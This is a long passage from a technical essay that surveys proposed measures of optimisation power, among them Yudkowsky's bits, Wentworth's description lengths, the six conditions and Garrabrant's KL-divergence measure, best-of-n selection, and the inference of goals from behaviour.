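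A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed measuring from the status quo instead of the worst outcome, since someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 should get more credit than someone who already had the million and did nothing. The inventors replied that this makes the denominator zero, which is true if the status quo is the baseline average. Other reference points can give absurd scores. Measured from X3, the baseline total is 4/8, but X6 and X7 alone contribute 7/8, so their "share" is 1.75 and the second-best outcome scores −0.81 bits.

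Another commenter suggested giving up bits if the measure is to use utilities. We could divide the gain over the baseline by the standard deviation of baseline utility, which measures its typical spread, or by the largest possible gain. Second place then scores 0.59 standard deviations when the utilities are 0, 9 and 10, and −0.59 when they are 0, 1 and 10. As a fraction of the largest possible gain, it scores 0.73 in the first case and −0.42 in the second. Both versions agree with the intuition and don't depend on the utility scale's zero or unit.

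But both measures are sensitive to extreme outcomes. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of 1000 to X6 would reduce the fraction of the largest gain from 0.71 to 0.0025. The standard deviation ignores impossible outcomes, but a one-in-a-million chance of a utility of minus one million would lower X6's score from 1.09 to about 0.0035. The danger that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel saw in their own measure therefore applies to these alternatives instead.

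### Wentworth's description lengths

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) proposed that to optimise the world is to reduce the number of bits needed to describe it in a particular code. Suppose the code gives short descriptions to worlds that contain a house and long descriptions to worlds that contain only piles of lumber. Builders who turn the lumber into a house then shorten the world's description.

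The proposal rests on a standard result about codes. Morse code uses a single dot for "e", which is common, and four symbols for "q", which is rare. More generally, if we expect outcome x with probability q(x), the most efficient code uses −log₂ q(x) bits to describe it. If outcomes actually follow a different distribution pₐ, the average length of a description is

−Σ pₐ(x)·log₂ q(x),

which information theorists call the cross-entropy of the two distributions.

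To connect this with utility, we choose the code so that better outcomes have shorter descriptions. Let Z be the sum of 2ᵘ⁽ˣ⁾ over all outcomes, which must be finite, and let q(x) = 2ᵘ⁽ˣ⁾/Z. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The description of x then has a length of

−log₂ q(x) = log₂ Z − u(x).

Averaging over the outcomes of action a gives

expected length = log₂ Z − expected utility.

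Since log₂ Z is the same for every action, the action with the highest expected utility also has the shortest expected description. For the eight outcomes, Z is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128, or 255, and log₂ Z is about 7.99. Describing X0 takes 7.99 bits, X6 takes 1.99 and X7 takes 0.99. The average length at baseline is 4.49 bits, so a process that always brings about X6 saves 2.5 bits.

Wentworth's bits are easy to confuse with those of Altair's absolute optimisation, which Bagiński discusses in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*. Better states need more bits in Altair's system and fewer in Wentworth's. X6 happens to take about 2 bits in both, but X7 takes 3 in Altair's and 0.99 in Wentworth's.

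The saving of 2.5 bits is exactly the gain in utility, so it depends on the same arbitrary unit:

| Utility scale | Average length at baseline | Length for X6 | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 4.49 | 1.99 | 2.5 |
| u + 100 | 4.49 | 1.99 | 2.5 |
| 2u | 7.42 | 2.42 | 5 |
| 10u | 35.00 | 10.00 | 25 |

Adding 100 to the utilities doesn't change the saving, because it multiplies Z and every 2ᵘ⁽ˣ⁾ by the same factor. Doubling the utilities doubles the saving. Wentworth's bits therefore depend on the unit of utility but not on its zero, which is the opposite defect to that of Altair's growth rate. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* draws the same conclusion and does not consider the equivalence a useful measure of optimisation power.

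Wentworth noted this freedom. He showed that αu has a matching distribution for every positive α, so each set of preferences corresponds to a family of codes. In the discussion that followed, however, he maintained that compression, unlike utilities alone, gives a meaningful sense in which changes are large or small. His critic had imagined 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, of which a person dislikes a quarter and likes the rest equally. Identifying one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits instead of 100, so satisfying her requires hardly any compression. Wentworth thought this was the right result, because such a large target is easy to hit and other agents lose little by letting her have what she wants.

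But the difference of 0.42 bits is Yudkowsky's score, −log₂(3/4), which comes from the size of the target, not from the code based on her utilities. If the disliked states have a utility of 0 and the liked ones 1, satisfying her saves 0.25 bits in Wentworth's code, but this rises to 2.5 bits if the liked ones have a utility of 10. We get the fixed amount he wanted only if we go back to counting outcomes.

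The critic also objected, as some of Yudkowsky's readers had, that such a count doesn't measure effort. Suppose a wall has ten rows of ten cubbyholes, and one person wants ten heavy rocks in the bottom row while another wants them in the top row. If the rocks are interchangeable, each arrangement is one of about 17 trillion, so either result counts as about 44 bits, but filling the top row takes much more work. Wentworth replied that the extra energy could have shortened the description of some other part of the world, so filling the top row gives up bits that the count leaves out. This reply is a reason to include more of the world in the calculation, but it doesn't supply a unit for utility.

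### What the equivalence is good for

The equivalence still gives a second way to think about expected utility. We can split the expected description length into two parts:

expected length = entropy of pₐ + KL divergence of pₐ from q.

The entropy is lower when the process makes the outcome more predictable, and the KL divergence is lower when its outcomes are distributed more like q.

| Distribution of outcomes | Entropy | KL divergence from q | Expected length | Expected utility |
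|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 1.49 | 4.49 | 3.5 |
| Always X6 | 0 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 6 |
| Same as q | 1.96 | 0 | 1.96 | 6.03 |
| Always X7 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 7 |

Wentworth interprets an agent as trying to make the world look like a particular model, but the table shows that this interpretation is incomplete. A process that matches q exactly does slightly better than one that always brings about X6, but worse than one that always brings about X7. A commenter pointed out that an agent with complete control would always choose the best outcome, and so would never match q.

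The interpretation becomes exact when the process can't change the entropy, because only the KL divergence remains. Wentworth also showed how to rewrite other problems in this form. Suppose an agent can choose whether a coin or a die determines some result. We can say that the coin is flipped and the die is rolled whatever she chooses, and record both results along with which one she used. The entropy of the full record is then the same for either choice.

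Some utility functions have no upper limit, but a description can't be shorter than zero bits. Suppose each paperclip is worth one unit of utility and the world has room for n of them. Describing a world with k paperclips then takes almost exactly n + 1 − k bits. As n increases, the length of every description grows without limit, but each extra paperclip still saves one bit. Wentworth therefore keeps only the differences between lengths, which are enough to compare actions, though the length of a single description then has no meaning by itself.

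Wentworth hoped that his formulation would lead to better foundations for theories of agency, including arguments for expected utility in which negentropy replaces the money in a money pump. He also suspected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already developed it. In a comment on Wentworth's post, MacDermott confirmed that the same cross-entropy appears in Friston's theory of active inference, in which agents act to make their observations match what they expect or prefer. Friston adds a term for the information an agent expects to gain, and often constructs the preferred distribution from a utility function, as Wentworth does.

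The free scale α might also have a physical meaning. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that real systems, like q, favour better options by degrees rather than always choosing the best one. The scale would then describe how strongly a system distinguishes between a good option and a slightly better one. One author asked where this scale comes from and how to find it, and the commenter did not answer.

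*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats optimising power as a dial of this general kind. At 0, four states keep their initial probabilities, and at 10, only the most valuable state is still gaining probability. The dial lets us reason about what happens as power increases, but we have to choose its setting ourselves. If the dial multiplies the utilities before we construct q, its number has no fixed meaning either, because a setting of 1 on the scale u gives the same distribution as a setting of 1/2 on the scale 2u.

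A lemma in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper on fitting language models to preferences, shows one way to avoid this. If we set a limit on how far the resulting distribution may diverge from a reference distribution, rescaling the utilities changes the dial's setting but not the distribution. In the eight-outcome example, q has a KL divergence of about 1.04 bits from the baseline, so a process of this kind with that limit produces q whether we write its utilities as u, 2u or 10u + 100.

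## Six conditions on a utility-based measure, and Garrabrant's proposal

Each of these proposals started from a formula whose defects became clear later. In *Optimisation Measures* (August 2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel instead first specified what a utility-based measure should do, then asked which formulas would do it.

Their measure, OP(p, pₐ, u), has three inputs: the baseline distribution p, the distribution pₐ of outcomes when the process acts, and the utility function u. Its value is a number, or plus or minus infinity. If EU(p) stands for the average of u under p, the six formal conditions are:

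- Continuity: small changes in p, pₐ or u produce only small changes in OP(p, pₐ, u).
- Invariance under positive scaling: OP(p, pₐ, αu) = OP(p, pₐ, u) for every α > 0.
- Invariance under translation: OP(p, pₐ, u + β) = OP(p, pₐ, u) for every number β.
- Zero for unchanged expected utility: OP(p, pₐ, u) = 0 whenever EU(pₐ) = EU(p).
- Strict monotonicity: OP(p, pₐ, u) > OP(p, p′, u) whenever EU(pₐ) > EU(p′).
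- Convex-linearity: OP(p, λpₐ + (1 − λ)p′, u) = λ·OP(p, pₐ, u) + (1 − λ)·OP(p, p′, u) for every λ from 0 to 1.

The two invariance conditions are there because a vNM utility function has no natural unit or zero. The zero condition and strict monotonicity together give the score the same sign as the change in expected utility. Convex-linearity means that a process that tosses a coin to choose between two others scores the average of their scores. It holds exactly when a lottery's score is the expected score of its outcomes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted this property because Shannon's entropy is likewise the average information content of single outcomes.

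They added an informal seventh condition, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". Their example of weirdness was the brittleness of their own utility-share measure, where an outcome that could never happen changed the score. An interesting measure would lead to insights that are hard to reach from utilities directly. It should relate to utility as information relates to probability, not as odds do, since odds only restate a probability in another form.

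None of the earlier measures meets all six formal conditions. Yudkowsky's expected score and the utility share both satisfy the invariance conditions and convex-linearity, but fail the other three. Yudkowsky's measure is discontinuous when outcomes tie. If the utility of X5 rises gradually from 5 to 6, the score for X6 stays at 2 bits until the two outcomes tie and then drops to 1.42. Altair's growth rate is not invariant under translation.

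### Agents that are indifferent to everything

Taken literally, the six conditions contradict each other. Suppose a process that always brings about X6 has some positive score k. If we divide all the utilities by 10, then by 100, and so on, invariance under scaling keeps the score at k. The utilities approach zero, so by continuity the score must also be k for an agent that gives every outcome a utility of zero. But that agent's expected utility never changes, so the zero condition gives it a score of 0.

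We can fix this by excluding constant utility functions and requiring continuity only among the rest. This loses little, because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has no preferences for a process to satisfy. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel do not mention the exclusion, but without it their main result would describe an empty set of measures.

### What the conditions leave

That result is a description of every measure that satisfies the six conditions. The proof has five steps:

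1. Any distribution is a mixture of sure outcomes. By convex-linearity, OP(p, pₐ, u) is therefore the average of f(x) under pₐ, where f(x) is the score for bringing about x with certainty. The function f may depend on p and u, but not on pₐ.
2. By strict monotonicity, a lottery with a higher expected utility has a higher average of f. Lotteries with equal expected utility must also have equal averages. If they did not, we could make the higher-scoring one very slightly worse (or the other slightly better, if the first is already as bad as possible). The lottery with the lower expected utility would then have the higher score. So f and u rank all lotteries in the same way.
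3. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two functions that rank all lotteries in the same way differ only by a positive affine transformation. So f = a·u + b for some positive a and some b.
4. A process that changes nothing must score zero, so the average of f under p is zero. This gives b = −a·EU(p), and the score becomes a·(EU(pₐ) − EU(p)).
5. By the invariance conditions, adding a constant to the utilities must leave a alone, and doubling them must halve it.

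If we write s for 1/a, the result is

OP(p, pₐ, u) = (EU(pₐ) − EU(p)) / s(p, u),

where s is a positive number that serves as the unit of utility. Conversely, the formula meets all six conditions for any continuous, positive s that ignores added constants and grows in proportion to the utilities. Dividing the gain over the baseline by some other difference in utility looked earlier like one repair among several. If we accept the six conditions, it is the only one. The score is simply expected utility, on a scale whose zero is the baseline average.

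As an example of s, *Optimisation Measures* gives the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes, u(x₁) − u(x₂), but this can be negative or zero. Suppose x₁ is X7 and x₂ is X0, and an agent has the reverse of the usual preferences, with a utility of 7 for X0 and 0 for X7. A process that always brings about X0 raises her expected utility by 3.5, but the formula divides this by −7 and gives a score of −0.5. If she were indifferent between X0 and X7, the formula would divide by zero. Taking the absolute value would correct the sign but not the division by zero. The range, which is the utility of the best outcome minus that of the worst, avoids both problems because it is positive for every utility function that isn't constant.

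### Why this is not yet an impossibility

The theorem in *Optimisation Measures* shows that measures satisfying the six conditions exist, and it characterises all of them. The "Impossibility" in the paper's full title refers to satisfying the seventh condition as well, which is too vague to appear in a proof. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel think that a rescaled expected utility isn't interesting, but they concede that s might depend on p and u in a subtler way that is interesting. They therefore call their result only "moderately strong evidence" that no measure can satisfy all seven conditions.

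We can get a strict impossibility by making the test for weirdness precise. We require that an outcome with zero probability both at baseline and under the process has no effect on the score. Suppose the baseline always gives A, and the outcomes A, B and C have utilities of 0, 1 and 1. Then a process that always produces B and one that always produces C have the same positive score k, because their gains in utility are equal.

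Now suppose the utility of C rises to 2. C is an impossible outcome for the process that produces B, so that process still scores k. The process that produces C now gains twice as much, so it must score 2k. If the utility of B then rises to 2 as well, the process that produces C still scores 2k, because B is an impossible outcome for it. But the utilities are now 0, 2 and 2, double what they were at the start, so by invariance under scaling the same process must score k. Since k is positive, it cannot equal 2k, so no measure can meet this requirement along with the other six.

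The argument works only if the baseline rules out some outcomes. If every outcome has at least a small chance at baseline, we can use the standard deviation of baseline utility as the unit, and all the conditions hold. But the score is still very sensitive to rare, extreme outcomes, as we saw with the one-in-a-million disaster.

For a given baseline and utility function, the choice of s does not affect which process ranks higher. It matters only when comparing agents with different preferences, or comparing different situations. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* doubted that such comparisons make sense. They imagined two agents identical except for their goals, one easy and the other impossibly hard, and asked whether a universal measure should rate the agents equally, because they would do equally well with the same goal, or favour the one that succeeds. The reply was that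 the agent with the easy goal probably has more optimisation power. That may be unfair, but it is consistent with measuring success rather than ability.

### The robbery objection

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* questioned the zero condition and strict monotonicity. Suppose someone who wants to maximise her expected income can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. Strict monotonicity implies that taking the job shows more optimisation power, but the commenter saw no reason to assume that the robbery requires less of it.

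The objection holds even if the job pays no more than the robbery. The argument in the second step of the proof also works here with continuity in place of convex-linearity, so processes with equal expected utility must have equal scores. A robbery that paid as much as the job would therefore score the same, however much planning it took. If the robbery left her expected income at its baseline level, it would score zero.

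According to the reply, optimisation power could reasonably measure how difficult a result is to achieve rather than how desirable it is, but we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation. If someone neither enjoys robbing banks nor makes much money from it, her ability to do it is perhaps not that impressive. The reply also suggested that a desirable result is some evidence that a person had a wide range of options, because people choose among their options by desirability. A difficult result is not evidence of this, since we don't expect people to seek out difficulty.

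The commenter's example again reflects the difference between power and effort. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same result as strict monotonicity, since a smaller income ranks lower and so scores less. The example therefore counts against any measure of success, whether or not it uses utilities. Still, it shows that the zero condition and strict monotonicity are choices about what to measure, whereas the invariance conditions follow from what a vNM utility function is. The defenders of the six conditions said much the same in a later comment. They would certainly keep invariance, but thought the other two could be dropped if someone had a conceptual argument about what the measure is for.

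### The least change that does as well

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel preferred to drop convex-linearity because of an idea from the agent foundations researcher Scott Garrabrant. He starts with a measure of how much a process disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals. He then defines the process's optimisation power as the smallest disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good.

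*Optimisation Measures* uses KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, though others are possible. The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)],

where outcomes with P(x) = 0 contribute nothing. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. In terms of codes, it is the average number of extra bits we need if outcomes follow P but we describe them in a code designed for Q. It isn't symmetric. If Q rules out something that can happen under P, then D(P‖Q) is infinite, but D(Q‖P) may be finite.

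For a process that raises expected utility, Garrabrant's score is the minimum of D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ with EU(p′) at least as high as EU(pₐ). Suppose a process always brings about X6 in the eight-outcome example. Its distribution has infinite divergence from the baseline, because it rules out seven outcomes that were possible. Many other distributions also have an expected utility of 6. The one with the smallest divergence gives X7 a probability of about 0.65 and X6 a probability of 1/8, with the remaining 0.23 spread over X0 to X5. Its divergence is 1.07 bits, so this is the score, and any divergence beyond that doesn't add to it.

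The score uses utilities only to decide which distributions are at least as good as pₐ. Every positive affine transformation of u gives the same answer, so both invariance conditions hold. A complete ranking of lotteries is enough to define the score without a utility function. The ranking can even break the independence axiom, as in Allais's problem, though the other conditions might then fail.

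Strict monotonicity holds for gains. If we take the p′ closest to the baseline that achieves a given gain and mix in a little of the baseline, the result is slightly worse but even closer to the baseline, so a smaller gain always scores lower. Convex-linearity fails. An even chance of X4 or X6 has an expected utility of 5 and scores 0.33 bits, while the separate scores of X4 and X6 average about 0.55. For small gains, doubling the gain roughly quadruples the score.

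Someone who still wants a rule for mixtures could replace convex-linearity with convexity, so that a mixture scores at most the average of its components' scores. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel mention this possibility but had not explored it when they wrote. Garrabrant's measure already satisfies convexity for gains.

When the baseline and the utility function are fixed, Garrabrant's measure still ranks gains by expected utility. It adds a comparison between different baselines. Suppose one process raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.75, and another raises it from 0.001 to 0.251. Dividing the gain by the range gives 0.25 for both. Garrabrant's measure gives 0.21 bits for the first and 0.41 for the second, so the same gain scores higher when success was originally less likely.

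### The two directions

We could also minimise D(p′‖p), with the two distributions the other way round. For the eight outcomes, the two versions nearly agree about modest gains but not about large ones:

| Expected utility achieved | Least D(p‖p′), as proposed | Least D(p′‖p), reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (baseline) | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| 6.5 | 1.91 | 1.62 |
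| 7 (always X7) | infinite | 3 |

In the last row, the only distribution as good as a sure X7 is a sure X7 itself. It gives zero probability to the other seven possible outcomes, so the proposed divergence is infinite. The reversed divergence is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. An infinite score for reaching the best of eight outcomes seems too high, although only a process that never fails could get it.

The reversed version is also closer to Yudkowsky's measure. Suppose we know only the ordering of outcomes, and want a distribution that is at least as good as a sure X6 whatever the utilities. It must give no probability to X0 to X5. Of the distributions that meet this condition, the baseline restricted to X6 and X7 has the smallest divergence from the full baseline, which is, as before, Yudkowsky's score of 2 bits. If we also know that the utilities are 0 to 7, we can accept some risk of a worse outcome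 in return for a better chance of X7, and the smallest divergence falls to 1.01 bits. For a sure outcome, the reversed score is therefore never higher than Yudkowsky's.

The distribution that achieves this minimum is a tilted baseline, which multiplies each outcome's baseline probability by a constant factor for every unit of utility. For an expected utility of 6, the factor is about 1.97, close to the factor of 2 in Wentworth's q. But here the expected utility that the process achieved determines the factor, so we don't have to choose it.

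The choice of direction matters most for outcomes that are impossible at baseline. If the baseline always gives X0, a process that produces X7 half the time scores 1 bit in the proposed direction. In the reversed direction its score is infinite, as is the score of every other improvement on X0. This violates strict monotonicity, which is a reason to prefer the proposed direction.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought Garrabrant's measure was "not obviously weird", but the proposed direction fails the test they used against their own earlier measure. If we add to the eight outcomes an impossible one with a utility of 1000, a distribution p′ that gives it a probability of 0.0025 and otherwise follows the baseline has an expected utility of about 6, and diverges from the baseline by less than 0.004 bits. The score of a process that always brings about X6 therefore falls from 1.07 bits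 to almost zero because of an outcome that can't happen.

In the reversed direction, an impossible outcome has no effect, because giving it any probability takes infinitely many bits. But if the extra outcome has a one-in-a-million chance at baseline, X6 scores only about 0.02 bits. This is easier to defend, since making that outcome a few thousand times more likely would have done as well.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought the most promising next step was to ask how scores should add over a series of events, as Shannon had done for information. The reversed score is additive only in some cases for two independent copies of the eight-outcome problem whose utilities add. If a process achieves an expected utility of 6 in each copy, the separate scores total 2.01 bits, and the joint score is also 2.01 bits. If it achieves 7 in one and 5 in the other, the separate scores total 3.32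 bits, but the joint score is still 2.01 bits because it depends only on the total expected utility.

### Losses

Garrabrant's original idea covers only gains. For losses, *Optimisation Measures* subtracts the smallest disturbance that would bring the world back from pₐ to something as good as the baseline, which is the minimum of D(pₐ‖p′) over all p′ with EU(p′) ≥ EU(p). A process that always brings about X0, the worst outcome, scores only −1 bit, because an even chance of X0 or X7 is as good as the baseline and assigns X0 a probability of 1/2. A process that always brings about the best outcome scores plus infinity.

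The paper proves strict monotonicity in detail for gains and states that the case of losses is similar, but the property can fail for losses. Consider a process that always brings about X3, which gives an expected utility of 3. To get back to 3.5, we have to move a probability of 1/8 to X7, so the process scores log₂ (7/8), or −0.19 bits. A second process follows the baseline except that it moves a probability of 0.1 from X7 to X0. Its expected utility is only 2.8, but it is 0.13 bits from the baseline, so it scores at least −0.13 bits, which is higher than the first process's score.

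The difficulty of recovery depends on the whole of pₐ, whereas the score for gains depends only on its expected utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also describe a version for a process that lowers utility on purpose, which can fix this mismatch. It uses the smallest change to the baseline that does at least as badly as pₐ. The score then depends only on expected utility, strict monotonicity holds for losses as well as gains, and the worst outcome scores minus infinity.

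### Choosing the best of many samples

We can calculate both a divergence and a Yudkowsky score exactly for best-of-n selection, a simple process that draws n samples from the baseline and keeps the one that ranks highest. Engineers use it to improve the answers of language models by having the model write n answers and a separate program rate them. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* measures "how much optimization we have done" by the divergence of the selected distribution from the baseline, which is the reversed direction.

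Let r be the share of baseline probability that lies below an outcome, and suppose no two samples ever tie. For a single sample, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that all n samples fall below r is rⁿ, so the best of them has the probability density n·rⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 at baseline. The divergence in nats is therefore the average of ln(n·rⁿ⁻¹), or ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln r. Since that average is −1/n, the divergence is

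ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1000 this is 5.91 nats, or about 8.5 bits. Yudkowsky's score for the selected outcome is −ln(1 − r) nats, which averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 1000 this is 7.49 nats, or about 10.8 bits.

The two figures differ by 2.27 bits. Noise accounts for 1.44 bits, which is the score Yudkowsky's measure gives a single random sample, where the divergence is zero. The other 0.83 bits arises because Yudkowsky's measure scores each run as if its result had been the target, whereas the divergence treats all the runs as one distribution of better and worse results.

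The formula for the divergence depends on the assumption about ties. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that many earlier papers had treated it as exact when it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outcomes, the divergence cannot exceed 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. With our eight outcomes, the best of a thousand samples is almost certainly X7, so the divergence is 3 bits, while the formula gives 8.5. The formula is nearly exact when each outcome is so improbable that the same one is unlikely to appear twice among the samples.

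How much of this change is wasted depends on the utility function. Suppose utility is the chance of beating a fresh sample from the baseline, which is n/(n + 1) for best-of-n selection without ties. Of the distributions with the same chance of winning as best-of-1000, the one closest to the baseline is less than a millionth of a bit closer than best-of-1000 itself, so almost nothing is wasted. In Garrabrant's direction, best-of-1000 is about 1,431 bits from the baseline, because it makes the lower outcomes extremely unlikely. But the closest equally good distribution is again about 8.5 bits away, so the score is the same.

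The divergence doesn't measure the work involved, either. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a procedure that keeps drawing samples until one passes a fixed threshold. If we set the threshold so that the procedure wins as often as best-of-1000, it needs about 500 samples on average, but its divergence is higher than that of best-of-1000, at 8.97 bits.

OpenAI makes a related point, that "not all nats are equal". For small divergences, best-of-n selection gets more improvement per nat than reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step to earn higher ratings. But when OpenAI trained models by reinforcement learning, it could typically reach about 10 nats before the results began to get worse by the standard that mattered, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence.

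Results can get worse because the ratings are only a proxy for what people want. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, stress that the value of best-of-n selection depends critically on the quality of the proxy. If the ratings had nothing to do with what we want, the best of a thousand samples would still be 8.5 bits from the baseline, but our expected utility would be unchanged, so Garrabrant's measure would be zero.

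## Telling what a process wants from how strongly it pursues it

Every measure so far takes the preferences as given. An observer who sees only what a process does has to infer its preferences too, and the score depends heavily on what she infers. Suppose a process always brings about X6 in the example with eight equally likely outcomes. This same behaviour scores 2 bits on Yudkowsky's measure if the process has the usual ranking, from X0 as the worst to X7 as the best. With the reverse ranking, it scores 0.19 bits, because seven outcomes are at least as good as X6. It scores 3 bits if X6 is the process's favourite, and 0 if the process is indifferent between all eight.

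### Any behaviour maximises something

We can make any process look like a perfect optimiser by choosing a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the process does and 0 to everything else. A rock, for example, would be a perfect optimiser of lying still. A sensible baseline fixes this case, because the rock would have stayed where it was anyway and so scores about 0 bits. But a baseline doesn't help with thirty tosses of a fair coin, which score 30 bits if we wait for the result and then rank that exact sequence highest.

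Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction to question a popular argument from coherence to the conclusion that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Coherence is roughly the requirement that nobody can exploit an agent's choices with something like a money pump. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* says others had already noticed that any behaviour maximises some utility function, and gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* applies the point to whole histories, since an agent could rate the history that occurred above every other. Even someone who pays to trade A for B, B for C and C for A again may be getting exactly what she wants, if she ranks that sequence of trades first.

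*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but denies that such a utility function is informative. Its main example is a robot that simply twitches, without trying to twitch for as long as possible. A robot with that goal might protect its power supply. We can write down the twitching robot's utility function only after we have seen what it does, so the function doesn't explain its behaviour or help us predict the next twitch.

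### Paying for the goal

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky had already proposed a test that rules out these utility functions. He used it to answer the problem of the coin tosses, and it comes from a version of Occam's razor called minimum message length. Treating a process as an optimiser helps only if stating what it wants and how powerful it is shortens our description of what happens by more than the length of that statement.

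Reporting 30 flips of a fair coin takes 30 bits. Suppose we instead explain the flips by saying that a mind wanted exactly this string and always gets what it wants. We save 30 bits by leaving out the flips, but we need 30 bits to specify which of the 2³⁰ possible strings the mind wanted. We also need some bits to state that the mind exists and how powerful it is, so the message ends up longer than before.

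A coin that lands heads 30 times is different, because "all heads" takes only a few bits to state. But Yudkowsky sees no need to say that the coin wants to land heads when we can just say that it always does. He therefore also requires that there be no better description that leaves out optimisation.

A process that responds to changing circumstances can meet both requirements. Suppose that every day someone offers a process three of the eight outcomes, chosen at random, and it always takes the one it ranks highest. Reporting each choice takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. There are 40,320 ways to rank eight outcomes without ties, so stating the ranking takes 15.3 bits, and the ranking determines every choice. From the tenth day, stating the ranking takes fewer bits than reporting all the choices so far. The process doesn't take the same outcome every day, so no rule as simple as "always heads" can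 describe its choices. Listing its choice from each of the 56 possible sets of three would take 88.8 bits.

If the process sometimes takes one of the other two options, with equal probability, the ranking takes longer to pay for itself:

| Chance of taking the best option | Average bits saved per day | Days until the ranking pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.58 | 10 |
| 90% | 1.02 | 16 |
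| 60% | 0.21 | 72 |
| 40% | 0.014 | about 1,100 |

These figures leave out the few bits needed to state that there is an optimiser and how reliable it is. Yudkowsky compares this to a business transaction, in which we use some of our evidence to establish that there is an optimiser, some to identify its target and some to measure its power, and must gain more from the remaining evidence than we used. If a process pursues its goal only weakly, it may take years to recover the evidence we used to identify that goal.

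Yudkowsky expects talk of goals to be most useful when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it. Its usefulness depends on the observer, because a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human brain as we predict a machine, without needing to mention what the person wants.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* develops the same idea in two ways. In the first, a system seems goal-directed to someone if her best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising expected utility. For example, she could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is much quicker to work out what she would play to win. In the second, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as a maximiser. The twitching robot is not goal-directed by this definition, because a program that just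 prints "twitch" is shorter than one that models the world and a utility function.

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but it differs by at most a constant between any two languages. That constant matters little for a long record of behaviour, but for ten days of choices it could easily be larger than the 15.3 bits in question.

Shah replied that relying on the observer's best model proves too much as an argument for AI risk. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by assuming the laptops want something, but this is no reason to fear that laptops will take over the world. One response was that a mouse is also goal-directed but isn't dangerous, and that danger increases with the amount of optimisation power in our best model of the system. This seems right, but then we still need a way to measure that power.

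### A dial for optimising power

The dial in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, by Winter Cross, Léo Cymbalista, Alfred Harwood and Jose Faustino, is part of a formal definition. An optimiser in their sense is a rule that takes a power k of 0 or more, a value function g and a starting distribution p, and returns a new distribution over states of the world. The rule must have four properties:

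1. When k is 0, the new distribution is the same as p.
2. When k rises, the expected value of g never falls.
3. As k grows without limit, the probability of exceeding any level below the highest value of g approaches 1.
4. As k grows without limit, the expected value of g approaches its highest value.

Properties 3 and 4 are equivalent if g has both an upper and a lower limit, but they differ when its values are unlimited. A rule without property 3 could raise the expected value by putting a tiny probability on better and better states, while leaving nearly all the probability on worthless ones. A rule without property 4 could put nearly all the probability on excellent states, while a tiny chance of worse and worse ones lowered the expected value.

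The definition doesn't give k a unit. If we relabel any optimiser's settings so that setting k does what setting k² did before, the result is still an optimiser. Setting 0 still changes nothing, a higher setting still never lowers the expected value because k² rises with k, and the limits are the same because k² grows without limit. The same argument works for any increasing function of k that is 0 at 0 and has no upper limit. We can therefore say that a setting of 4 gives at least as high an expected value as a setting of 2, but not that it is twice as powerful.

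This ranking holds only within one rule and for one goal. All four properties apply to a single value function at a time, so we could use k² for one value function and k³ for another. We then can't tell from equal settings whether two processes with different goals are equally powerful. The ranking may also be trivial. Cross and his colleagues' definition includes a rule that goes straight to one of the best states for any k above 0, so a setting of 0.001 does as well as a setting of a million.

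Their main example, the Boltzmann optimiser, is more specific. For a finite set of states, it gives state x the probability

p(x)·e^(k·g(x)) / Σ p(y)·e^(k·g(y)),

where the sum runs over every state y. Each extra unit of value multiplies a state's relative probability by eᵏ. This looks as though it gives k a unit, but, as before, doubling the values and halving k changes nothing. With two equally likely states, the better one gets a probability of e/(1 + e), or about 73 per cent, whether the values are 0 and 1 with k = 1 or 0 and 2 with k = 0.5. An observer who sees the better state 73 per cent of the time can work out k multiplied by the difference in value, but she can't tell how much of it is power and how much is strength of preference.

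One remedy is to fix the scale of the values. When they model a continuous world, Cross and his colleagues rescale each value function to run from 0 to 1. The values in our eight-outcome example then become 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on, and the distribution that matches Wentworth's code has a k of about 4.85. But this rescaling divides by the range, so k is still as sensitive to extreme outcomes as before. If we add a ninth outcome with a utility of −993 and a one-in-a-billion baseline chance, the process behaves almost exactly as it did, but its k rises to 693.

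### Preferences and rationality

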